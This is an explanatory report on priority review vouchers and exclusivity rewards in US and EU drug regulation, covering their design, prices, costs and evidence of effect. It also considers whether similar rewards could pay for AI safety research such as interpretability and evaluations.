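# Exclusivity rewards such as priority review vouchers as incentives for AI safety work

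## Exclusivity as a reward, and the argument for using it in AI safety

An exclusivity reward is an advantage over competitors that a government grants a company in return for socially useful work. The reward can be a quicker decision from a regulator or extra months in which nobody else may sell a copy of the company's product. Most of the experience with such rewards comes from medicine. The United States, the European Union and Japan grant years of protected sales to companies that develop drugs for rare diseases, and US law also rewards companies for developing new drugs for tropical diseases and for testing existing drugs in children. Whether similar rewards could encourage work on AI safety is a newer question.

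### Work that firms neglect

Some work is worth more to society than to the firm that does it, and firms tend to do too little of it. Research is the standard example. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that one firm can use a discovery without using it up, and that the discoverer can only partly exclude others, so much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and adds benefits that no price reflects, such as the protection a vaccine gives to the neighbours of the person who takes it.

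In medicine the gap is widest where patients are poor or few. About a billion people have neglected tropical diseases, most of them in low-income countries, and companies that answer to shareholders have little reason to develop drugs for them. *The Impact of the US Priority Review Voucher on Private-Sector Investment* (Robertson, Stefanakis and colleagues, 2012) reports that less than 2 percent of the new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Companies also have little commercial reason to develop drugs for rare diseases, even in rich countries. Developing a drug costs about as much for a small market as for a large one, sometimes more because trial patients are hard to find, and there are fewer sales to recover the money. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that US regulators approved just ten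 drugs for rare conditions in the decade before Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act of 1983.

### Push, pull and payment without cash

A government that wants more of this work can fund the effort in advance, which economists call a push incentive, or reward the result, which they call a pull incentive. Grants, contracts and tax credits are push incentives. *Design of a Transferable Exclusivity Voucher Program* (Boyer, Kroetsch and Ridley, 2022) lists four kinds of pull incentive: a promise to buy a set volume at a set price, a lump sum on approval, a longer period with limited competition, and a priority review voucher, which is a tradable right to faster review of a drug application. In 2019, the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation together provided $300 million in push funding for malaria, and other governments and foundations provided about $200 million more. There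 was also a pull incentive, since a company that won approval for a new malaria drug could expect a voucher worth roughly $100 million.

The choice between grants and pull rewards is largely about who carries the risk. A laboratory keeps its grant if the idea fails, while a company seeking a pull reward gets nothing. The company therefore has a stronger reason to succeed and, if it knows its odds are poor, a reason to stay out. Sayed and Snyder show that pull funding selects firms that are more likely to succeed, but also lets them collect rents, meaning profit beyond what they needed to take part, on their good odds as well as their low costs. Pull funding also requires the government to define success in advance, which a grant-maker can largely avoid.

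Unlike prizes and purchase commitments, an exclusivity reward needs no appropriation, which makes it attractive to a government short of cash or a legislature that will not vote for new spending. But when a drug goes an extra year without competition, its price stays high for a year longer. Boyer and colleagues expect insurers to bear most of that cost and spread it across premiums. They estimate that a program raising US drug spending by $2 billion in a year would add $5 to a family premium of $10,000, and they liken it to a broadly distributed tax. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, also note that exclusive rights encourage research but make markets less efficient, because some people who would have bought the product at a competitive price go without it at the protected one.

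Faster review can reward a developer without keeping copies off the market, but hurrying one application leaves reviewers less time for the others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges voucher users an extra fee to cover the work, about $2.5 million in fiscal year 2025 according to Duke University's page on the program.

Any of these rewards can go to a company for something it would have done anyway. Additionality is the share of rewarded work that would not have happened without the reward. It is the most important figure in judging such schemes, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without the reward. Bagley and colleagues ask whether orphan drug incentives now go to "inframarginal" products, meaning drugs that ordinary profits would have brought to market. Asking companies helps only a little. The US Government Accountability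 Office interviewed seven drug sponsors for a 2020 report on vouchers, quoted by Duke University. All seven called vouchers a factor in their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. Even these answers may overstate the vouchers' effect, since companies that stand to earn vouchers have an incentive to praise the program.

### One drug, four instruments

The word "exclusivity" covers several legal devices that are easy to confuse. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* distinguishes patents, which the patent office may grant at any point in a drug's development, from exclusivity, which takes effect when the FDA approves the drug and limits what the agency may approve afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* (2019) divides exclusivity into protection of the market and protection of test data. Priority review affects only how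 quickly the regulator reviews a drug.

| Instrument | Effect | Starts | US length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Others may not make, use or sell the invention | On grant | Until 20 years after filing |
| Market exclusivity | The regulator may not approve a competing version for the same use | On approval | 7 years for a rare-disease drug |
| Data exclusivity | Competitors may not rely on the originator's test data to win approval | On approval | 5 years for a new active ingredient |
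| Priority review | The regulator aims to decide in about 6 months instead of 10 | On application | Once per application |

Suppose a company files for a patent on a new compound in year 0 and, after trials and review, the FDA approves the drug in year 12 for adults with a rare disease. Without any restoration, the company has eight of its twenty patent years left. US law can restore some of the lost time, though *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers* points out that development uses up some of the patent term even after restoration.

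Approval also starts two periods of exclusivity. Data exclusivity runs to year 17, and orphan drug exclusivity, the market exclusivity that comes with approval for a rare disease, runs to year 19. Neither makes any difference as long as the patent holds, because the patent keeps copies out until year 20. Patents often outlast exclusivity. Bagley and colleagues cite a finding that exclusivity outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 through 1994, but for only 18 percent of those approved between 2005 and 2014.

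If a court struck down the patent in year 14, a generic manufacturer could normally seek approval by showing that its copy behaves like the original in the body and relying on the original company's trials for everything else. Data exclusivity prevents this until year 17, or year 16 in some cases where the manufacturer challenges a patent. A rival could still seek approval by running its own trials, unless the drug also has orphan drug exclusivity, which bars the FDA from approving the same drug for the same use until year 19, whoever produced the data. The Congressional Research Service notes that repeating the trials costs so much that the two protections may have much the same effect in practice.

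Neither exclusivity period stops a rival from selling a drug with a different active ingredient for the same disease. And since February 3, 2026, when Congress amended the Orphan Drug Act, orphan drug exclusivity has covered only the approved use rather than the whole disease, as Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains. In the example, the company's orphan drug exclusivity for adults would not stop the FDA from approving another firm's version for children. If the company itself runs studies in children at the FDA's request, it earns pediatric exclusivity, which adds six months to the patent protection and to each of the two exclusivity periods. The patent protection would then end halfway through year 21.

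Data exclusivity limits who can use a company's data to seek regulatory approval. Many major markets, including the United States and the European Union, apply it even when the company has made its data public, as *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* explains. Syed (2025) emphasizes this protection in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, which treats a new drug as two pieces of knowledge, the compound and the proof that it is safe and works in people. The proof accounts for around 70 percent of development costs by the industry's preferred estimates, but patents protect it only indirectly.

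Finally, if the original application gets priority review, the decision comes about four months sooner. The patent still expires in year 20, so the company sells under patent for eight years and four months instead of eight years. Its exclusivity periods start and end four months earlier, so their length doesn't change.

A priority review voucher is not itself exclusivity, because it doesn't bar competitors or postpone any expiry date. Congress created the vouchers in 2007. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) explains that a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected disease receives the right to priority review of another drug, which it can use or sell. Congress added rare childhood diseases in 2012, and in February 2026 it revived that part of the program through September 2029 (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by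 2026 government funding bill*, 2026). According to Ridley, a voucher is valuable because sales come earlier, the product spends more of its patent life on the market, and it gains time on competing drugs. A voucher can therefore lengthen the period a product sells without copies by letting sales start earlier, whereas the transferable exclusivity voucher that Boyer and colleagues advocate would delay the end of that period.

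Both kinds of voucher apply the reward to a second product, because exclusivity over a malaria drug is worth little when the people who need it cannot pay. A 2012 US law gave certain antibiotics five extra years of exclusivity, but Boyer and colleagues consider it a weak incentive because the drugs earn little and the extra years arrive a decade or so after launch. The same extension could be worth a great deal for a best-selling diabetes drug.

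### From drugs to AI

Here, AI safety work means research that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and evaluations that measure how likely they are to do so. In interpretability research, for example, scientists study the computations inside a model to find out how it arrives at its answers. In red-teaming, a type of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to get a model to misbehave, for example by helping with a biological weapon. These two kinds of work resemble Syed's two pieces of knowledge in a drug, the compound and the trial data. Rivals can copy an interpretability method once they see it, while a red-team result is evidence about a particular product.

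No one appears to have worked out a voucher or an exclusivity period for AI safety in any detail. The nearest thing is Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, where the Orphan Drug Act serves as a blueprint, but what Arbel borrows from the act is its tax credit. Arbel also suggests patents on safety methods, which the owner would have to license to competitors on fair terms, and lighter regulatory procedures for firms that lead on safety. The argument for an exclusivity reward therefore has to be put together by analogy with drugs. It has four premises, and it needs all of them:

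1. Left to themselves, AI developers do too little safety work.
2. A government holds something exclusive that developers value enough to change what they do.
3. Officials can define the work in advance and verify that a developer has done it.
4. Paying in exclusivity beats the other ways of paying.

The claim that AI developers do too little safety work rests on the same reasoning as the claim that drug companies neglect some diseases. As Arbel observes, a laboratory that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability cannot stop its competitors from adopting it, so it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. For drugs, the evidence is the neglect before the rewards existed and, more importantly, the increase in approvals afterwards. US approvals of orphan drugs rose from ten in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act to 274 between 2006 and 2015. It is unclear how much of that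 rise the law caused, because changes in drug prices and laboratory methods over the same years also made small markets more profitable.

What a government can offer as a reward depends on what it controls. No company may sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so the agency can offer one firm an earlier decision or withhold approval from its competitors. An earlier decision is valuable only if companies would otherwise have to wait for one. For frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, the closest equivalent would be pre-release review, in which a government or an appointed body examines a model before the public can use it. Voucher sales provide evidence of the value of faster review, since their prices record what companies have paid to save a few months. The FDA's experience since 2025 with a newer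 voucher, which officials award at their discretion and which promises review in one to two months, is also relevant because faster review is worth offering only if the review remains sound.

The most demanding part of a pull incentive is defining success and verifying it. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is precise enough for a research grant, with a universal vaccine at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus, which is the sort of target a reward for success requires. If the terms are vague, the government can decide after the fact that the winner fell short, and companies that foresee this will invest less. Vague terms also let in work that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. Under the Orphan Drug Act, Congress first defined a rare disease by whether a company could expect to recover its costs. A year later it added a ceiling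 of 200,000 patients, which was easier to apply but less closely tied to that economic purpose. For pediatric exclusivity, the FDA itself requests the studies it wants. In AI, the terms would have to separate safety from general capability, and Arbel calls the difficulty of telling them apart the most serious objection to subsidising safety research.

An exclusivity reward is hardest to justify when compared with other ways of paying for the same work, because it could work as intended and still be worse value than a tax credit, a prize, a government contract or protection from liability. The comparison depends partly on how much drug buyers paid for extended protection, how much of that money reached the companies that did the neglected work, and how often the reward went to drugs already in development. The orphan drug record is hard to use here because the act gave companies a tax credit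 and exclusivity together. In AI safety, society gains most from a safety method when every developer uses it, and exclusive rights over the method would hold that back. To avoid this conflict, the reward would have to apply to something other than the safety work, much as the developer of a malaria drug collects its reward on a different medicine.

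## Tradable vouchers for faster review or longer exclusivity

### From a journal article to a statute

Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, three academics at Duke University, proposed the priority review voucher in *Developing Drugs For Developing Countries* (2006). They observed that compounds against diseases of the poor often did well in the laboratory but went no further, because nobody expected to earn back the cost of clinical trials. Meanwhile, the FDA gave priority to drugs that seemed novel, so some very lucrative drugs waited longer for review. Of the 29 drugs launched in the 1990s that reached $1 billion in sales by their fifth year, 15 had gone through standard review, which took about eighteen months at the time, compared with about six for priority review.

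A company with a likely blockbuster would pay the developer of a neglected drug well for a voucher that saved that year. The proposal valued a voucher at $322 million for a drug in the top tenth by sales. Such a drug was worth $2.92 billion, and at a discount rate of 11 percent, receiving the same income a year sooner is worth about 11 percent of the total. FDA review has since become faster, and a voucher now saves about four months rather than the year assumed in the proposal. By the same method, that would be worth a little over $100 million.

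Ridley and colleagues also described a simpler design, in which the government auctions the faster review and gives the proceeds to the developer. An auction would let the government decide how much to reward each drug, rather than leaving the reward to depend on a voucher's sale price. They preferred the voucher partly because faster access to blockbusters and new drugs for poor countries appeal to different constituencies, and they thought a government would be more likely to approve the two together.

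According to Duke University's history of the program, a reporter at the paper's press event in March 2006 told the authors that Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas would be interested. Brownback met them and drafted an amendment. The president signed the program into law on September 27, 2007, and it took effect a year later (Stefanakis, Robertson and colleagues, 2012, *Analysis of Neglected Tropical Disease Drug and Vaccine Development Pipelines*). Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for the malaria drug Coartem.

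The 2006 paper proposed requiring the developer to give up its patent rights on the neglected drug and find at least one manufacturer for it. Congress left both requirements out of the law, and ten years later Ridley was still urging it to make companies plan how patients would get the drugs.

Congress then extended eligibility to rare pediatric diseases in 2012 and, in 2016, to medical countermeasures, which are products for public health emergencies such as a bioterror attack. The tropical disease program has no end date, but Congress has only authorized the pediatric program for a few years at a time. The pediatric program lapsed on December 20, 2024. According to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a drug that had its rare pediatric designation by that date could still earn a voucher if the FDA approved it by September 30, 2026.

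The law of February 3, 2026 removed those conditions and extended the program to September 30, 2029. It also required a study of whether the vouchers work. Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* reports that the Government Accountability Office has five years to deliver it. The study could arrive as late as February 2031, well after Congress has to decide on the next renewal.

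### From eligibility to redemption

The rare pediatric disease program produced 15 of the first 22 priority review vouchers, according to *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* lists the eligibility conditions. The drug must treat or prevent a serious or life-threatening disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, mainly children. It must contain an active ingredient the FDA has never approved. The application must rely on studies in children and cannot also seek approval for adults.

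The drug must also qualify for priority review itself, by offering a significant improvement over existing treatments. Ridley notes that if a competitor reaches the market first, the second drug for the same disease is less likely to count as an improvement, so a company can spend years on trials and fail to earn a voucher. He thinks the rule may still be worth having, because it discourages marginal drugs and keeps vouchers scarce.

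The company requests the voucher in its marketing application and receives it when the FDA approves the drug, according to the industry association BIO (2025). Officials do not decide how large the reward should be. The drug that uses the voucher does not have to relate to children or rare diseases. The U.S. Code does not limit how many times a countermeasure voucher can be sold before someone uses it. Companies cannot transfer the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers that the FDA introduced in 2025. The agency has awarded none of these since May 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

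A company can find a buyer for its voucher within weeks of receiving it. On September 17, 2026, the FDA approved Ultragenyx's gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome, a fatal childhood disease, and awarded the company a voucher. On October 8 Ultragenyx agreed to sell the voucher for $203 million in cash to a buyer it did not name, according to secwatch.observer's *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The deal could close only after an antitrust waiting period. Sellers don't always keep the whole price. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell a voucher for $190 million that autumn but owed about half of the net proceeds to the former owners of a business called RTTI.

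To use a voucher, a company tells the FDA which application it is for. The countermeasure statute requires this notice at least 90 days before the company submits the application. Giving notice commits the company to paying the user fee, though under the pediatric rules (reproduced by FindLaw) it could still transfer the voucher until it submitted the application. The fee is the difference between the agency's average cost for a priority review and for a standard review in the previous year (FDA fee notice, 2025). For fiscal year 2026 it was $1,962,472, about $520,000 less than the year before (Lachman Consultants, *Fee Rate Announced for Using a Priority Review Voucher*, 2025).

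The FDA then aims to decide on the application within six months. It can still refuse approval, because the voucher speeds up the review without changing the standard of evidence. Refusals are rare because companies save vouchers for the drugs they are most confident in. Ridley, Martín Lasanta and colleagues (2024), in *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, knew of only one drug that used a voucher and failed to win approval.

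### What four months are worth

Suppose a drug will earn a steady $600 million a year in profit, and a voucher brings its launch forward by four months. All values below are as of the earlier launch date and use a continuously compounded discount rate of 10 percent a year, so a dollar received t years after that date is worth e^(−0.1t) dollars.

The gain depends on when competitors can enter. If protection ends on a fixed date, as with a patent that expires in a given year whatever the FDA does, the company gets four more months of profit at the start and gives up nothing at the end:

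Gain = (600 ÷ 0.10) × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 1/3)) ≈ $197 million

That is just under the $200 million the company would earn in those four months, because a little of it arrives late. The time left on the patent makes no difference, since the company would have earned all the later profit anyway.

If protection lasts ten years from launch, the company gains the same four months at the start but loses four months at the end, when copies arrive earlier too. It sells for exactly as long as before and simply collects the money sooner:

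Gain = 197 × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 10)) ≈ $124 million

The difference of about $72 million is today's value of the four months lost a decade from now.

Real drugs fall between these two cases. US law restores some of the patent time that a drug loses in review, so a drug reviewed faster gets less time back. The 2006 proposal assumed that most drugs launched earlier would also lose protection earlier, as in the $124 million case. A voucher would then bring both the original drug and its generic copies to market sooner.

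The example leaves out competitors. Ridley and Régnier (2016), in *The Commercial Market For Priority Review Vouchers*, included them when estimating what vouchers would have been worth for treatments approved between 2007 and 2009. Nearly half the value came from earlier sales, less than a quarter from a longer period before generic copies, and the remaining third from taking market share from rival drugs. Earlier income is also worth nearly twice as much as longer protection in the example.

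A head start over rivals that adds 2 or 3 percent to annual profit would be enough to produce that third, since in the example each 1 percent added over ten years is worth about $38 million. For society, though, most of this part of the value is a transfer between companies, because patients who take the first drug to arrive would often have taken the second. If both companies buy vouchers, the advantage disappears.

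The value of a voucher also varies widely from drug to drug. Ridley and colleagues (2024) estimated what a similar voucher would have been worth in the European Union for ten products that had used US vouchers, assuming that it sped up approval by six months and left the arrival of generics unchanged. The estimate was €13 million for an insulin combination and €411 million for an HIV drug, with a median of €98 million across the ten products. If generics also arrived earlier, the median fell to €79 million.

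Faster review is worth paying for only if review is what keeps the product off the market, and some of the delay in that study had little to do with the regulator. European accelerated review took 182 days less than standard review on average, but only 66 days less after subtracting the time when the regulator stopped the clock for the company to gather more information. In much of Europe, sales also have to wait after approval while each country decides on price and reimbursement. If France, Italy and Spain had also made those decisions within 120 days, the median value would have doubled to €196 million.

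### Prices from 2014 to 2026

Early sales suggest that buyers and sellers did not know what a voucher was worth. In July 2014, Regeneron paid $67.5 million for one to speed up the review of its cholesterol drug Praluent. *Researchers Urge Caution on Expanding Priority Review Voucher Programs* (Brennan, 2016) reports that Ridley and Régnier's model valued a voucher at about $256 million for a drug with fifth-year US sales of $1 billion, and analysts expected Praluent to sell more than that. Regeneron seems to have got a bargain, although it looks smaller in hindsight because the 2024 European study valued a voucher for Praluent at €54 million, about half the median.

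Thirteen months after Regeneron's purchase, AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher. In the model, a price of $320 million corresponds to fifth-year sales of $1.25 billion, so AbbVie must have expected to use the voucher on a blockbuster. By all these figures, a voucher is worth about a quarter of a drug's expected fifth-year sales.

Prices then fell, and fewer companies were willing to discuss them. When BioMarin sold a voucher for $125 million in 2017, RAPS's *As Transparency on Priority Review Vouchers Fades* (2017) reported that the buyer or seller had not been named in three deals that year. By the start of 2024 the usual price was about $100 million. It has roughly doubled since, as BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* (2026) and Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* show.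 Even without adjusting for inflation, it remains well below the 2015 peak.

| Date | Sale | Price, $ million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | To Regeneron | 67.5 | Brennan |
| August 2015 | United Therapeutics to AbbVie | 350 | Brennan |
| 2017 | By BioMarin | 125 | RAPS |
| 2025 | By Zevra | 150 | BioSpace |
| January 2026 | By Jazz | 200 | BioSpace |
| Spring 2026 | By Rocket | 180 | Fierce Pharma |
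| June 2026 | By Denali | 195 | BioSpace |
| October 2026 | By Ultragenyx | 203 | secwatch.observer |
| Autumn 2026 | By Egetis | 190 | Egetis Therapeutics |

### Why more vouchers mean a lower price

Suppose five companies are about to submit applications, and faster review would be worth $350 million, $320 million, $180 million, $120 million and $80 million to them, respectively. If one voucher is for sale, the top two companies bid against each other and the price ends up between $320 million and $350 million. If four are for sale, the sellers also have to attract the fourth company, which will pay at most $120 million. Since the vouchers are identical, they will all sell for about that or less. The four developers of drugs for neglected diseases then share at most $480 million, whereas a single developer selling the only voucher would have received more than $320 million.

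Ridley and Régnier warned Congress in 2016 that issuing more priority review vouchers would lower the value of each one. They estimated that a voucher would be worth more than $200 million if it were the only one that year and possibly less than $100 million if there were four. BioCentury's *Study warns against flooding Priority Review voucher market* (2016) gives the detailed figures as $234 million for one and between $39 million and $79 million for four.

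Supply grew much faster than that. The FDA had awarded 10 vouchers by June 2016, 22 by July 2018 and more than 60 by January 2024, or six or seven a year after 2016. Prices fell as the model predicted but settled at around $100 million, above its range for only four vouchers. Either the model's estimate of the number of valuable drugs in the queue was too low, or companies found the head start more useful than expected.

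The rebound is harder to explain. Jazz sold its voucher for $200 million in January 2026, while the pediatric program was lapsed and the supply of new vouchers looked likely to end. But Congress renewed the program the following month and prices stayed high. Vouchers don't expire, so buyers draw on a stock built up over years, and new awards may take time to replenish it. Buyers might also have had better drugs to use them on, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the sale prices alone.

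Dilution matters because the voucher's price is the entire reward. Ridley and Régnier compared the expected value of a voucher with the cost of a Phase III trial, the large and expensive last stage of testing. They concluded that a voucher worth less than $100 million would not justify running one, even when combined with the orphan drug tax credit. The 2024 study puts the whole cost of development at about ten times the value of a €100 million voucher. On these estimates, a voucher can help finish a drug that is already well advanced but can't pay for developing one from scratch.

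Congress widened the program in 2012 and 2016 without appropriating any money, but this lowered the price that companies working on tropical diseases could expect for their vouchers. A legislature that can grant a reward without spending money will be tempted to keep adding worthy causes. Ridley and colleagues recommend keeping eligibility narrow to protect the price. They advise against capping the number of vouchers, because a developer could not know whether any would be left when its drug was ready.

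### Who pays for a priority review voucher

The buyer pays the developer out of the profits it expects from launching early, and no existing drug keeps its monopoly for longer. The costs to everyone else are smaller and less visible. Rivals lose sales, and insurers start paying for the new drug four months sooner, although their members also benefit from it sooner.

The user fee is meant to spare other applicants a longer wait, but Ridley points out that the FDA can't hire staff each time somebody redeems a voucher and that federal pay limits make recruiting hard. If four vouchers were redeemed every year, the agency could plan ahead, and the fees at the time would have paid for about 22 reviewers. But the steady flow of vouchers that the FDA needs to staff its reviews conflicts with the scarcity that developers of neglected drugs need.

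Taxpayers also contribute, through the orphan drug tax credit. The 2006 proposal roughly estimated that patients would gain about $161 million from earlier access to the blockbuster, while the tax credit would cost up to $252 million and the FDA's review of the neglected drug another $2 million. The neglected drug therefore needed to be worth a little under $100 million to society for the benefits to exceed the costs, and the authors thought its value could be in the billions.

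That calculation assumes a saving of a full year. With a saving of four months, the patients' gain shrinks to roughly $50 million and the neglected drug has to be worth about $200 million, which is still not much for an effective malaria treatment. The calculation also assumes that patients benefit from the faster drug in proportion to its sales. Ridley and colleagues concede that a voucher might speed up a drug that sells well but does little for patients.

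### Longer exclusivity and the antibiotic problem

Doctors hold the best new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, which reduces sales. Congress tried to help with the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act of 2012, which adds five years of exclusivity to the antibiotic itself.

Boyer and colleagues estimate that one more year of exclusivity is worth about 25 percent of a drug's annual sales to its maker. They give the example of an antibiotic with annual sales of $100 million that gets five extra years of protection, starting ten years after launch. With that estimate and their discount rate of 10.5 percent, the five years are worth a little under $40 million on the day of launch. By the same calculation, one extra year for a drug with annual sales of $4 billion, starting two years from now, is worth about $820 million.

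Even the $40 million may be too high, because the extension often overlaps with a patent. For a new active ingredient, the act lengthens data exclusivity from five years to ten. If an antibiotic, like the drug in the earlier example, were approved in year 12 and patented until year 20, its data exclusivity would last until year 22 instead of year 17. Only two of the five added years would extend protection beyond the patent, and none would if the company recovered more than two years of patent time.

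Achaogen won approval in June 2018 for plazomicin, an antibiotic that qualified for the GAIN extension, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Extra protection in the 2020s did not help a company that could not survive its first year of sales. One bankruptcy doesn't measure the effect of the act, but it is the kind of failure we would expect from the arithmetic.

A transferable exclusivity voucher avoids the problem by moving the extra time to a better-selling drug, which may belong to another company. The idea goes back to at least 2000, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2018 would have created such a voucher for antimicrobial drugs, but the United States has never enacted one. Boyer and colleagues propose a voucher that would cover neglected diseases more broadly. A company would receive it when the FDA approves its drug, provided the company has a plan for getting the drug to patients.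 Whoever uses the voucher would have to announce the chosen product a year ahead, so that generic manufacturers can adjust production and insurers can adjust premiums. The extension would start when the product's other exclusivity runs out.

The ratio of about 25 percent is the product of two figures. Delaying copies of a branded drug by a year adds only 42 percent of a year's sales, in present value, because the drug's sales do not drop to zero when copies arrive. The company keeps 58 percent of those added sales on average, and the rest goes to wholesalers, pharmacies, insurers and other intermediaries.

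Boyer and colleagues want a voucher to be worth around $1.5 billion, enough to cover clinical trials, including failed ones, and some of the cost of distribution. That is more than seven times what Ultragenyx received for its priority review voucher. To keep the reward from going much higher, they would shorten the extension for the best-selling drugs. A drug with annual sales under $6 billion would get a full year, and one with sales of $12 billion or more would get three months.

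Because of the steps, selling slightly more of a drug in the wrong year could cost the company almost half a billion dollars. A drug with sales just under $8 billion would get nine months, worth almost $1.5 billion, while one with sales of $8 billion would get six months, worth $1 billion. A sliding scale would avoid this.

The reward is large because buyers of the extended drug pay for it. Extending exclusivity on a $6 billion drug by a year adds about $2.5 billion to its sales, of which its maker can keep $1.5 billion. The extra cost to insurers and patients is less than $2.5 billion, since they would have spent something on the generic version and some insurers recover part of the money as intermediaries. But what they pay differs from what the developer receives, and if the developer sells its voucher, the buyer also takes a share.

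One objection to longer exclusivity as a reward is that it is unfair to make people with diabetes pay for somebody else's antibiotic. The inventors of the priority review voucher raised this point in 2006, noting that consumers of a different drug and their insurers would pay for a patent extension. David Ridley, one of those inventors, and his co-authors on the later design respond that patients themselves pay very little. For the cancer drug Keytruda, at about $173,000 a year, patients paid 2 percent or less of the cost. The rest falls on insurers, who spread it over everyone's premiums. Ridley and his co-authors add that controlling an infectious disease protects people who never catch it.

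The answer is strongest for very expensive drugs, where patients hit their annual spending limit whether or not a generic exists. It is weaker for ordinary prescriptions such as the blood thinner Xarelto, for which Medicare patients paid 13 percent of the cost, or about $780 a year. Uninsured patients might have to wait longer for a version they can afford, so Boyer and colleagues suggest requiring the manufacturer to offer them coupons and other assistance. Spreading a cost across premiums makes it easier to bear without reducing the total.

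The European Union has come closer than the United States to adopting this kind of voucher. In 2023, as part of a reform of EU medicines law, the European Commission proposed that the developer of an important new antimicrobial receive an extra year of data protection, and that it could use the year on another of its products or sell it to another company. The developer would have to disclose the direct financial support it had received for the research and show that it could supply the antimicrobial. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the reform and kept a version of the voucher.

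The Commission proposed limiting the program to ten vouchers over fifteen years. This limits the cost to European health systems, but Ridley and colleagues oppose caps of this kind for priority review vouchers. A company starting on an antibiotic today might need a decade to finish it and can't know how many vouchers will be left by then.

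## Whether priority review vouchers produced new research

Congress wanted priority review vouchers to prompt new drug development, but voucher prices only measure what companies will pay for a faster review. By the end of 2024 the FDA had awarded 14 vouchers for tropical diseases, and by August 2025 it had awarded 61 for rare pediatric diseases (FDA, 2025). Some of the drugs that earned them would have reached the market anyway. To estimate how many, researchers have compared diseases that qualify for vouchers with diseases that don't.

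### Trials for tropical diseases

*The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development* (Aerts, Barrenho et al., 2022) is the most careful attempt to measure whether the voucher produced new research on tropical diseases. It covers 13,803 mid-stage and late-stage trials of drugs and vaccines that started between 2005 and 2019. The study uses a triple difference, which makes three comparisons in turn, because a simple before-and-after count could include increases in trials that were unrelated to vouchers.

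The researchers measured how the number of new trials for a disease changed once it became eligible for a voucher. They subtracted the change for heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke, which have no chance of qualifying. They then subtracted the same difference in registries outside the United States, because a company that wants a voucher must register its trials in the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The remainder should be the effect of the voucher, provided nothing else raised the number of tropical disease trials in the US registry alone.

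The remaining effect was 0.41 extra trials a year per disease, with a standard error of 0.40 (p = 0.31), which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The US registry recorded 1,029 trials for the eligible diseases over the fifteen years, or roughly three per disease per year across about two dozen diseases, so the central estimate amounts to an increase of about one seventh. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 trials to a gain of 1.2. The data rule out a boom in tropical disease research, but they are compatible with both no effect and a rise of a third.

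The study has other weaknesses. Trial records before 2005 are incomplete, so most of the diseases have only two years of data from before the program. The records don't link successive trials of the same drug, and Aerts and colleagues could not separate companies from nonprofits. Their results table also lists impossible p-values (above 1) for three of the later periods. The estimates for those periods are all smaller than their standard errors, so correcting the mistake would not reveal an effect. The method also has a likely bias in favour of the voucher. If developers began registering trials in the United States that they would otherwise have registered elsewhere, it would count those trials as new research.

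Three FDA researchers, Kerr, Henry and Miller, got a more hopeful result in 2018. In *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, they counted development programs in a commercial database that also covers laboratory and animal work, and found 523 new programs for tropical diseases since the law passed. For diseases with at least 10 million cases a year, companies and nonprofits started an average of 21 programs a year between 2000 and 2006 and 53 a year between 2007 and 2016. For less common diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12.

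Development for other infectious diseases also grew, so Kerr and colleagues used it as a comparison group. Their regression showed a statistically significant increase for the less common tropical diseases but only a marginal one for malaria and tuberculosis, which made up 66 percent of the new programs. They said they were not fully confident in how they had specified the regression. They also noticed jumps in new programs in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, the year after several vouchers sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. But they could not connect another large jump, in 2013, to vouchers, which makes the other two less persuasive as evidence that vouchers had an effect.

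Both studies may be right. Of the 523 programs, 85 percent had failed or not yet reached human trials. Early laboratory work costs much less than a large trial, so a company might start more of it for a chance at a voucher without running more of the trials that Aerts and colleagues counted. Patients benefit from the extra projects only if some of them succeed.

A third group, Jain, Hwang and colleagues (2017), looked at the point between the two, when a drug enters Phase I, its first tests in people. Gosnell, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases*, summarise that study as finding that 32 new products for neglected tropical diseases entered Phase I between 2000 and 2007, and 34 between 2008 and 2014. These products fell from 1.9 to 1.5 percent of all drugs entering Phase I. Because the later period is a year shorter, their number per year rose by about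 20 percent, but the number for drugs of all kinds rose by more than 50 percent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) adds in *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020) that counting new entrants would miss a voucher's effect on drugs already in development, which companies might move into later trials.

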